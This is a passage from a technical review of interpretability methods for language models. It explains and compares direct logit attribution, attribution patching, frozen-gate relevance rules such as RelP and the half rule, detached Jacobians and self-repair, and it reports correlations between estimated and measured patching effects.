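Attribution patching with a zero baseline then gives each neuron the score $a_i(w_i\cdot q)$, which is its direct logit attribution. If a second prompt replaces the zero baseline, the score is the change in direct logit attribution from the base activation to the source activation. For an earlier MLP layer, $q$ also has terms for all the routes through later layers. Dropping those terms turns attribution patching into direct logit attribution.

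Freezing the divisor is essential for the equality. For RMSNorm with $n$ coordinates, the ordinary gradient, which includes the effect on the divisor, is

$$q = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(d - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{n\sigma}\,r\Big),$$

and multiplying it by $r$ gives zero. Doubling the whole stream doubles the divisor too, so the logits stay the same. As a result, the zero-baseline scores of all the components add up to zero instead of to the logit difference. In the example above, neuron 1 would get a score of 0.24, although its direct logit attribution is 1.5 and removing it lowers the metric by 1.0. The gap is so wide because a single write makes up much of a two-coordinate stream. In a real model one neuron changes the divisor far less, but the total is still zero.

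Direct logit attribution has to approximate only one nonlinearity, normalization, whereas attribution patching from an earlier layer has to approximate many others as well. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on 480 prompts from the indirect-object task by patching the residual stream before each layer. It was no more accurate in a model without LayerNorm than in a comparable model with it.

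### Which earlier component caused the write

People also use "direct logit attribution through an MLP" for measuring how much of the MLP's write is due to an earlier component, such as an attention head. The formula above doesn't measure this because it takes the neuron's activation as given.

Suppose a GELU neuron has a pre-activation of 1, half of it from one head and half from another. (The normalization before the MLP has its own divisor, which must be fixed to make even this split exact.) The neuron's activation is 0.84, and its write to the logits is 0.84 times $(w_i\cdot d)/\sigma$. The first head's share of the 0.84 could be any of these:

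- 0.50, the amount by which the activation falls without that head
- 0.35, the activation that the head produces on its own
- 0.54, the slope of GELU at 1 times the head's input of 0.5
- 0.42, the neuron's output-to-input ratio, 0.84, times the same 0.5

By symmetry, the second head gets the same share as the first, so only the last method, freezing the gate, gives shares that add up to 0.84. It is not necessarily the best predictor of the effect of removing a head, because it gives each head 0.42, while removing one lowers the activation by 0.50. A paper that reports how many logits a head contributes through an MLP should therefore specify which linear map it used.

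### Erased writes

Direct logit attribution can be misleading even on the simpler question of what a component writes to the logits, if later components remove the write. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. They measured how much of a write $b$ remains in a stream vector $v$ with the ratio $v\cdot b/\lVert b\rVert^2$, which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if it is gone.

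For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 91% of the first-layer head's output. To check that they were responding to this output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the value inputs of these six heads. This prevented most of the removal, and the ratio stayed at 0.91.

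Direct logit attribution gives the writer and the erasers large scores of opposite sign. On ordinary text, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasers cancelled about 61% of the writer's apparent contribution on average. Janiak and colleagues then looked for words that the head's write happened to favour and built four prompts with those words as the correct answers. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head's attribution suggested that it helped the model choose "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution stayed the same, whereas the same replacement strongly changed the scores of the other high-scoring heads.

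The attribution was correct as a direct effect, because the head's write does favour "bottom", but it would be a mistake to conclude that the head uses the prompt to find the answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant write averages out, and also running activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, and the components that erase its write are also attention heads. But the same formula applies to every write to the residual stream, so the attribution for an MLP could be misleading in the same way.

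MLP layers can also erase what earlier layers wrote. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B often lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, based on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of an attention layer that promoted this token, those MLP layers lowered its logit less. An MLP with a negative direct logit attribution may therefore just be reducing a signal that an earlier layer made too strong, rather than responding to evidence against the answer.

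Direct logit attribution is more trustworthy for late MLP layers than for early ones, because early writes tend to keep less of their direction by the time they reach the output. Oskin found that, in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, a write made before the second layer keeps about 10% of its direction at the output, while one made in the last third of the model keeps up to 80%.

### Self-repair

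McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect, even though deleting a layer removes its write and may also disrupt the later layers that read it. After a deletion, later attention layers sometimes increased their contributions, which the researchers named the Hydra effect, and the late MLP layers erased less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

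Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They deleted heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used up to a million tokens per model and examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and for some tokens the logit rose after the deletion.

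Part of the repair came from normalization. In Pythia-160M, only the final normalization can respond to a change in a last-layer head, because the attention and MLP layers run in parallel. For one such head, replacing its output shrank the divisor on 91% of the selected tokens, and zeroing it did so on all of them. Across many layers of several models, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

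MLP neurons accounted for another part of the repair. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct logit attribution is 1, but deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many neurons like this in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, that layer has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest.

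Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) show in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that the amount of repair can depend on model size. They zeroed some of the heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task and computed direct logit attributions for the intact and damaged runs with the same divisor, which let them account for nearly all the measured change. In GPT-2 XL, deleting ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, all the other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed the rest.

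They also compared Pythia models after removing similar amounts of direct contribution, and repeated the test while holding the heads that responded most at their original outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 (a slight rise) | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

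The first column of numbers gives the fall that direct logit attribution would predict. For the smallest model, this prediction is far from the measured fall when the responding heads can adjust, but nearly right when they can't. For the largest model, the prediction is closer even when the heads can adjust, though still too high. The experiment covers one task and deletes only attention heads, so it doesn't show that the method generally improves with scale.

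Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that during "self-repair" the later components do what they always do, although the term suggests that the model detects damage and reacts to it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on a true statement to the value on its false counterpart, and the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. At each step they measured the contributions of later neurons and other directions in the weights.

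Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions. The contributions of 68 reliably followed a sloping line, and 52 of those opposed the original neurons' signal. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. However, the two figures come from different interventions, and swapping in another prompt's activation doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues picked directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion that opposed the signal may not hold for neurons in general.

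If later neurons respond this smoothly, a gradient taken in the base run can capture much of their response, which direct logit attribution leaves out because it holds their outputs fixed.

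## Freezing the gate: making the MLP linear at one input

Freezing the gate is another way to make an MLP layer linear around one prompt. Like the gradient, it lets later layers respond to a change, but it gives each neuron a different slope. It relies on the form of the smooth activation functions that most language models use:

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

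GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) both multiply a neuron's pre-activation $z$ by a number between 0 and 1, which acts as a gate. GELU's gate is 0.98 at $z = 2$, so nearly all of the pre-activation passes through, and 0.16 at $z = -1$. Holding the gate at its base-run value while the pre-activation changes makes the neuron's output linear in $z$.

### A linear layer with the same output

Let $c_i = \Phi(z_i)$ be the gate of neuron $i$ in the base run. Given some other input $\tilde{x}$, the frozen layer computes

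$$\tilde{m} = W_{\text{out}}\big(c\odot(W_{\text{in}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\text{in}})\big) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Only $\tilde{x}$ varies in this formula, so the layer is linear apart from a constant that comes from the biases. At the base input, each neuron's activation is $c_i z_i = a_i$, the same as in the original layer, so the output is the same too. A different prompt produces different gates and therefore a different linear map.

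For example, two GELU neurons with base pre-activations of 2 and −1 have activations of 1.95 and −0.16, whether or not their gates are frozen. If both pre-activations change to 1, the original neurons both output 0.84, while the frozen ones output 0.98 and 0.16.

Differentiating gives a different slope, because the gate also changes with $z$. By the product rule,

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,z\,\Phi(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\Phi'(z),$$

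where $\Phi'$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. Freezing keeps the first term and drops the second. At $z = 1$ the frozen slope is 0.84 and the derivative is 1.08. This is where the two differ most, along with $z = -1$. They agree at zero, where both are 0.5, and nearly agree beyond about ±3. SiLU behaves in the same way, with $\sigma$ in place of $\Phi$.

ReLU also fits this form, with a gate of 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones. The gate is constant on either side of zero, so its derivative adds nothing and the two slopes are equal. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the two slopes give identical scores for a whole network if ReLUs are its only nonlinearities. The slopes differ for GELU and SiLU, so a researcher has to choose between them.

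### Tangent, ray and secant

A third slope is available if the source run is known. For a neuron that moves from $z$ to $z'$, the three are:

$$\text{tangent: } \phi'(z), \qquad \text{ray: } \frac{\phi(z)}{z}, \qquad \text{secant: } \frac{\phi(z')-\phi(z)}{z'-z}.$$

On a graph of the activation function, the tangent touches the curve at the base point. The ray runs from the origin through the base point, and its slope is the frozen gate. The secant joins the base point to the source point, so it gives the neuron's true change.

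Ancona and colleagues showed that several older attribution methods amount to ordinary backpropagation with one of these slopes in place of the derivative. Gradient times input uses the tangent, and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation uses the ray. DeepLIFT, which scores inputs relative to a baseline input, uses the secant.

Here is how the tangent and the ray do on four moves of a GELU neuron:

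| Move of the pre-activation | True change | Tangent | Ray (frozen gate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | −1.11 | −1.09 | −0.98 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| 2 to −1 | −2.11 | −3.26 | −2.93 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.32 |

In the first row, the tangent is closer because it partly accounts for the gate's drop from 0.98 to 0.84, while the frozen neuron keeps the gate at 0.98. In the second row, the frozen gate is exact because GELU is zero at zero, so the ray passes through both points. In the third row, both estimates overshoot because GELU flattens below zero. In the last row, the tangent estimate has the wrong sign because GELU slopes slightly downwards below about −0.75.

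For small enough changes, the tangent is almost always more accurate than the frozen gate, because its error shrinks with the square of the change, while the frozen gate's error shrinks only in proportion to the change. If a pre-activation moves from 1 to 1.1, the activation rises by 0.109. The tangent gives 0.108 and the frozen gate gives 0.084, which is 23% too low. A smaller step would barely reduce that percentage. The frozen gate gives the right slope for a change that brings the pre-activation to zero, but that slope may be inaccurate for other changes.

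The secant is exact for a move of any size between a neuron's values in the two runs. For the patched neuron, it only reproduces the difference $a' - a$, which we already have from the two runs. For a later neuron, it is right only if the patch moves that neuron all the way to its source value, and a patch to one component usually moves it only part of the way.

In practice, the ray also requires an activation function that is zero at zero. The logistic function is 0.5 there, so its ray slope at $z = 0.01$ is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation gave meaningless attributions in networks with such functions, concentrating most of the score on a few inputs. GELU and SiLU are zero at zero, and their ray slopes stay between 0 and 1.

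### Conservation of relevance

The frozen gate comes from research on splitting a network's output into additive contributions, and researchers only later used it to predict the effects of patches. The earlier research began with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to work out how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to score attention heads.

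LRP starts with the output score and moves backwards, dividing each unit's "relevance" among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If unit $j$ has the pre-activation $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$ and the relevance $R_j$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

Implementations add a small number to the denominator in case $z_j$ is close to zero. Suppose a unit's inputs contribute 3 and −1, so that $z_j = 2$, and its relevance is also 2. The inputs then receive 3 and −1. The step leaves the total relevance unchanged, which is called conservation. If this holds at every layer, the scores of the inputs add up to the output. Biases complicate this a little. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts a bias as one more input, which takes its own share of the relevance.

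Gradient times activation can be read as a form of LRP, with the relevance of $x$ defined as $x\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x$. It conserves relevance in linear layers but not across a smooth activation function. For a SiLU neuron, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, derived

$$z\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = a\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a} + z^2\sigma'(z)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}.$$

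The left side is the relevance of the pre-activation, and the first term on the right is the relevance of the neuron activation. The last term is a surplus from differentiating the gate, which freezing the gate removes.

Researchers applied this idea to one part of the transformer after another. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that gradient times input breaks conservation in attention heads and in LayerNorm. The failure is worse in LayerNorm, where nearly all the relevance disappears, as it does at an unfrozen final divisor. They held the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor constant during the backward pass and kept the ordinary gradient everywhere else, including at the MLP's activation function. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes using the ordinary gradient there as an omission in early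 versions of LRP for transformers.

Achtibat and colleagues filled the gap with the identity rule. An activation function has one input and one output, so they pass all the relevance of the output to the input. This is equivalent to freezing the gate. With the slope fixed at $c = a/z$, the relevance of the pre-activation is $z\cdot c\cdot\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a$, which equals the output's relevance, $a\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a$. *MambaLRP* implemented the same rule by blocking the gradient through the gate in Mamba, an architecture that carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention.

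It is less clear whether freezing is the best way to treat attention. Achtibat and colleagues object that it stops relevance from flowing through the softmax. Their method, AttnLRP, instead uses a Taylor expansion with a bias term, because a softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both approaches with the measured effects of removing one token at a time in BERT, an older text model. On short movie reviews, the scores correlated with these effects at 0.52 with frozen attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When tokens were instead removed cumulatively in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and slightly worse on the long ones.

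### The half rule for gated MLPs

Freezing the activation function's gate does not make a gated MLP linear. With $c = \sigma(g)$ held constant, the neuron activation is $a = c\,g\,u$, which is still a product of two linear functions of the input.

Gradient times input counts such a product twice. Without biases, $g$ and $u$ are both linear in $x$, so $x\cdot\partial g/\partial x = g$ and $x\cdot\partial u/\partial x = u$. The product rule then gives

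$$x\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = c\,u\,\Big(x\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big) + c\,g\,\Big(x\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\Big) = c\,u\,g + c\,g\,u = 2a.$$

Each factor gets credit for the whole product. This error compounds with depth. A signal's score doubles at every gated MLP it passes through, so a path through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times.

The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient through the product, so that each factor receives half of the relevance. Writing $[\cdot]$ for a quantity held constant, one computes

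$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c\,g\,u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[c\,g\,u].$$

The value of $a$ doesn't change, but its gradient is half as large. Holding one factor constant and giving all the credit to the other would also conserve relevance. *MambaLRP* compared the two options in Mamba models, whose blocks contain a similar product. On a test that perturbs inputs in order of their relevance, the half rule scored 1.978 on movie reviews and 4.715 on images, while holding the gate branch constant scored 1.577 and 3.592. The proposed explanation is that the half rule preserves the gradient's direction, whereas holding one factor constant discards part of the gradient.

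The half rule is exact for a zero baseline, provided that both factors go to zero together. The product then falls by $a$, and the two scores add up to $a$. With a second prompt it generally isn't exact. Suppose $\phi$ is the identity and $g$ and $u$ are both 1 in the base run. If both rise to 1.1, the product rises by 0.21. The ordinary gradient gives 0.20 and the half rule 0.10. (Neither includes the extra amount that comes from changing both factors at once.) More generally, if both factors are multiplied by the same number $t$, the true change and the two estimates are

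$$\text{true: } (t^2-1)\,gu, \qquad \text{gradient: } 2(t-1)\,gu, \qquad \text{half rule: } (t-1)\,gu.$$

The half rule is closer to the true effect than the ordinary gradient only when $t$ is below one half. It therefore suits changes that mostly switch a neuron off, but for a slight change it predicts about half of the true effect.

The half rule matters even when the patch is to a neuron activation, which comes after the product in its own layer. The rule still applies to every later gated MLP on the way to the output, and it halves their responses to a small change. A correlation may not reveal this error, because halving all the scores would leave the correlation unchanged. The error would appear as a wrong balance between a neuron's direct effect and its effects through later MLPs.

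### RelP's rules

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues brought these rules to patching in *RelP*. Relevance patching has the same form as attribution patching,

$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (n' - n)\cdot\rho_n,$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are a component's base and source activations. The difference is that $\rho_n$ is the gradient of the metric in a model with frozen nonlinearities. The cost is still two forward passes and one backward pass. The rules, and the models in which the *RelP* experiments used them, are as follows.

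| Operation | Rule | What stays constant | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | LN-rule | The divisor | All eight models |
| GELU, SiLU | Identity rule | The gate, $\Phi(z)$ or $\sigma(z)$ | All eight models |
| Linear layer | 0-rule | Nothing, since the gradient is already right | All eight models |
| Product in a gated MLP | Half rule | Half of the product | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | AH-rule | The attention weights | None |

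Linear layers also have variants that reduce noise or emphasise positive contributions. *MambaLRP* found no noticeable benefit from the second kind in language models.

In code, a stop-gradient operation does all the freezing. It returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and blocks the gradient in the backward pass. (In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, it is called `detach`.)

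```
# hold(t): same value as t, but no gradient flows back through it

# LayerNorm (for RMSNorm, divide x by hold(rms(x)))
y = (x - mean(x)) / hold(std(x))

# ordinary MLP with GELU
a = z * hold(Phi(z))

# gated MLP with SiLU
p = g * hold(sigmoid(g)) * u
a = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * hold(p)

# score of any activation n
score = sum((n_source - n_base) * gradient(metric, n_base))
```

These changes don't affect the logits, so a simple check of an implementation is to compare the outputs with and without them. That check can't detect a gradient error such as a forgotten half rule, because the half rule doesn't affect the output. Adding up the zero-baseline scores at successive layers can reveal such an error, since the total should stay constant apart from the share that goes to biases. This test also requires frozen attention weights, because the ordinary gradient through attention breaks conservation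 too.

Arora and colleagues, who developed the method concurrently, do freeze the attention weights. They call the result a replacement model and prove that it conserves the total score from layer to layer. Freezing the weights also affects MLP scores, because a change can then pass through a head only via the values that the head moves between positions. An MLP therefore gets no credit for influencing where a later head attends. RelP's original experiments keep that route by using the ordinary gradient through attention, but as a result they don't conserve the total score exactly.

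The ray slopes and the half rule both make scores add up to the output relative to a baseline of zero, but RelP multiplies the resulting coefficients by the difference between two prompts. The scores of a layer's inputs then add up to the change in the frozen model's output between the prompts, which isn't generally the same as the change in the real model's output. Conservation therefore can't explain why RelP should predict patching results well. In experiments, RelP does predict them better than attribution patching for the MLP outputs of all eight models, but this doesn't follow from the derivation.

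### A whole language model frozen at one input

Freezing every nonlinearity, including the attention weights, turns an entire language model into a linear map for one prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and other open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The idea builds on earlier work on image-denoising networks with ReLUs and no biases. In such a network, multiplying the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs) by the input gives exactly the output.

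An ordinary transformer lacks this property, so Golden computes what the paper calls a detached Jacobian, which is the Jacobian of the model with its nonlinear factors held constant. It contains one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each token of the prompt, and the final output vector is

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The reconstruction is accurate to about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one part in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output.

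Golden then studied these maps using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input and output directions ranked by strength. A few directions are much stronger than the rest. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the strongest output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "one". Some of the input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

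In a small pilot, Golden took the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied it to the embeddings of other prompts. Mixing the result into Qwen 3 8B's own activations made the model continue "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. The Jacobian therefore contains something about the bridge that carries over to other prompts and can push the model towards that topic. The pilot didn't test whether the Jacobian predicts how the model would respond to a given change.

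For SwiGLU layers, Golden holds the whole factor $\phi(g)$ constant, so all the credit goes through the up projection. RelP's half rule divides the credit equally between the up and gate projections. Both versions reproduce the layer's output exactly.

### Exact at one input, wrong about changes

A linear map can reproduce a model's output to six digits and still misdescribe how that output depends on the input. A single gated neuron is enough to show this. Let $\phi$ again be the identity and let $g = u = 1$, so the neuron's activation is 1. The table gives each map's output at this point and its prediction for three changes.

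| Map | Output at the base point | $g$ set to 0 | $u$ set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real neuron | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gate branch held constant | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Up branch held constant | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Half rule | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Ordinary gradient | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

All three frozen maps reproduce the output, but each is wrong about at least one single change. The ordinary gradient predicts both single changes correctly, but multiplying it by the inputs gives 2, which is not the correct output.

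The reason is that reproducing an output constrains a linear map very little. In the case of Llama 3.2 3B, each row of Golden's map has 3,072 entries for every token, and matching one coordinate of the output imposes a single equation on all of them. Countless other maps satisfy the same equations. For a single input vector $x$ with output $y$, one of them is

$$J = \frac{y\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

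which gives $Jx = y$ exactly. Anyone could write it down from the input and output alone, without looking at the model's weights. A frozen model is much more informative than this, because its map comes from the weights and from the gates that were actually open. But that information is what makes it useful, and the accuracy of the reconstruction is no evidence of it.

Golden states that the detached Jacobian is valid only at the input where it was computed, and that it would be very different a short distance away. Golden's justification is that text consists of discrete tokens, so there is little need to explore the space between their embeddings. This is reasonable for describing how one output was computed, but it doesn't help with patching, which deliberately moves activations to other values.

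For a similar reason, conservation doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect each input's effect on the output. You et al. give the example $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, splitting the relevance evenly at each multiplication gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, but setting any one of the inputs to zero changes the output by 24.

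They also built two small image classifiers with the same weights that differed only in the order they multiplied three matrices. The two networks compute the same function, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. The scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the measured effects of removing pixels. The classifiers used attention layers without a softmax, so these figures aren't direct evidence about MLPs. But the same ambiguity exists in MLPs, because a SwiGLU neuron is a product of the three factors $g$, $\sigma(g)$ and $u$. RelP's rules assign no relevance to $\sigma(g)$ and split it evenly between $g$ and $u$. Giving each factor a third, so that $g$ receives two thirds in total, would conserve relevance just as well.

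The choice of linear map strongly affects which parts of a model look important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the same examples with RelP and with a version of integrated gradients, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.36. For a given task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard overlap (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.23 for attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 0.16 for individual neurons. The circuits that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

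## How closely the estimates match measured effects

Researchers compare the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the effects of real patches, because the derivations don't show which method predicts those effects better. The published comparisons range from nearly perfect agreement to none, partly because researchers tested different models and components and used different statistics.

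### Measures of agreement

Papers most often report the Pearson correlation $r$. On a plot of estimates against measured effects, $r$ is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if a straight line predicts nothing. Its square, $R^2$, is the share of the variance that the best-fitting line accounts for. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, compare only the order of the components. Another option is to add up the errors and divide by the total size of the measured effects:

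$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sum_i |\hat I_i - I_i|}{\sum_i |I_i|}.$$

These measures can give very different results when one component has a much larger effect than the rest. Suppose a model has five MLP layers, and three methods estimate the effect of patching each one.

| | Measured | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
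| Layer 3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Layer 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Layer 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.97 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Relative error | | 33% | 83% | 50% |

Method A gets the sign wrong for four of the five layers, but its Pearson correlation is 0.97 because nearly all the variance comes from layer 1. Method B is exact for the other four layers but misses the effect of layer 1, which lowers its Pearson correlation to 0.12. Method C estimates every effect at half its measured size, and this uniform error leaves both of its correlations perfect.

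The right measure depends on how the estimates will be used. To shortlist components for patching, a researcher needs the most important ones ranked at the top. Method A would work for this, but method B would be useless despite its better rank correlation. Reporting how many logits a neuron contributes requires small absolute errors, which method C's perfect correlations don't guarantee.

Real models show the same conflicts. Zhang and Wang ranked attention heads by estimated and by measured effect, and the two rankings agreed best for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72, so about 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. Yet for the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was 52% of the range of measured effects. A good overall ranking can also place an important head far too low. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, a head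 that detects repeated tokens was 7th by measured effect but only 27th by estimate, because its measured effect was 4.4 times the estimate.

Reducing the total error doesn't necessarily give a better shortlist. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which attention heads in Qwen3-8B to measure exactly, using estimates for the rest. In one test, an elaborate selection rule left 11% less error than the simple rule of measuring the heads with the largest estimates. But it found only 97.0% of the ten most important heads, compared with 99.2% for the simple rule.

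### The first comparisons

Nanda made the original comparison of estimated and measured effects on GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task, using scatter plots instead of a summary statistic. The estimates were good for most layer outputs, individual heads and the heads' internal parts, such as attention patterns. They were poor for the first MLP layer and whole residual streams, although the residual stream estimates still roughly showed where the important information was.

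The gradient also gave high scores to some backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Patching such a head can have little effect because its nonlinear responses cancel out over the full step from base to source value, but they don't cancel partway, so the slope at the base point is large. Nanda sees this as something of an advantage, since the score can help researchers notice a head that would look irrelevant in a full patch.

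The poor estimates for late residual streams came as a surprise. Nanda had expected them to be nearly perfect, because so little computation remains after that point, and blames LayerNorm. The formula for the unfrozen gradient from the discussion of direct logit attribution shows how large this error is. Let $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}'$ be the metric in the base and source runs, and suppose the two final streams have the same divisor and an angle with cosine $c$ between them. If the patch replaces the entire final stream, then

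$$\text{estimate} = \mathcal{L}' - c\,\mathcal{L}, \qquad \text{measured effect} = \mathcal{L}' - \mathcal{L}.$$

When the logit difference changes from 3.5 to −3.5 and the cosine between the old and new streams is 0.8, the measured effect is −7. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of −6.3 because it assigns no effect to the part of the change parallel to the old stream. Freezing the divisor gives exactly −7.

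Syed and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components in a four-layer model that completes a Python function's documentation with the name of its next argument. The relationship was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

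An $R^2$ of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531 for predicting measured effects from estimates imply that the two have almost the same spread, so the slope doesn't really support the reading that the estimates are too large. Scatter flattens any least-squares line, whichever variable it predicts, and the slopes for the two directions always multiply to $R^2$. Predicting estimates from measured effects would therefore give a slope of 0.27 / 0.531, or about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that the estimates are half as large as they should be.

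The evidence of overestimation is better for individual connections. Syed and colleagues took the connection with the most extreme estimate and moved its activation gradually from the base value to the source value. The metric followed a concave curve, so the tangent at the start overshot the final value. Two other outliers, both connections from the model's embeddings, had the same kind of curve. The model has attention layers but no MLPs, so none of these errors can come from an MLP's activation function.

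These two comparisons are now mostly of historical interest because both used small models and a single task, but they showed early on that a rough approximation can be useful. On average over three tasks, the connection scores recovered manually identified circuits better than a much slower search with real patches, even though their $R^2$ on one task was just 0.27.

### RelP's correlations for MLP outputs

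Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made a broader comparison, using their eight models and 100 indirect-object prompt pairs built from three almost identical templates. They patched the outputs of whole layers and calculated the Pearson correlation between the measured effects and each method's estimates. These are the results for MLP outputs.

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
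| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP's estimates match the measured effects better than attribution patching's in every row. For GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates have essentially no linear relationship with the measured effects, while RelP's have a nearly linear one. For Gemma2-2B, attribution patching's estimates already match well, so RelP has little room to improve on them.

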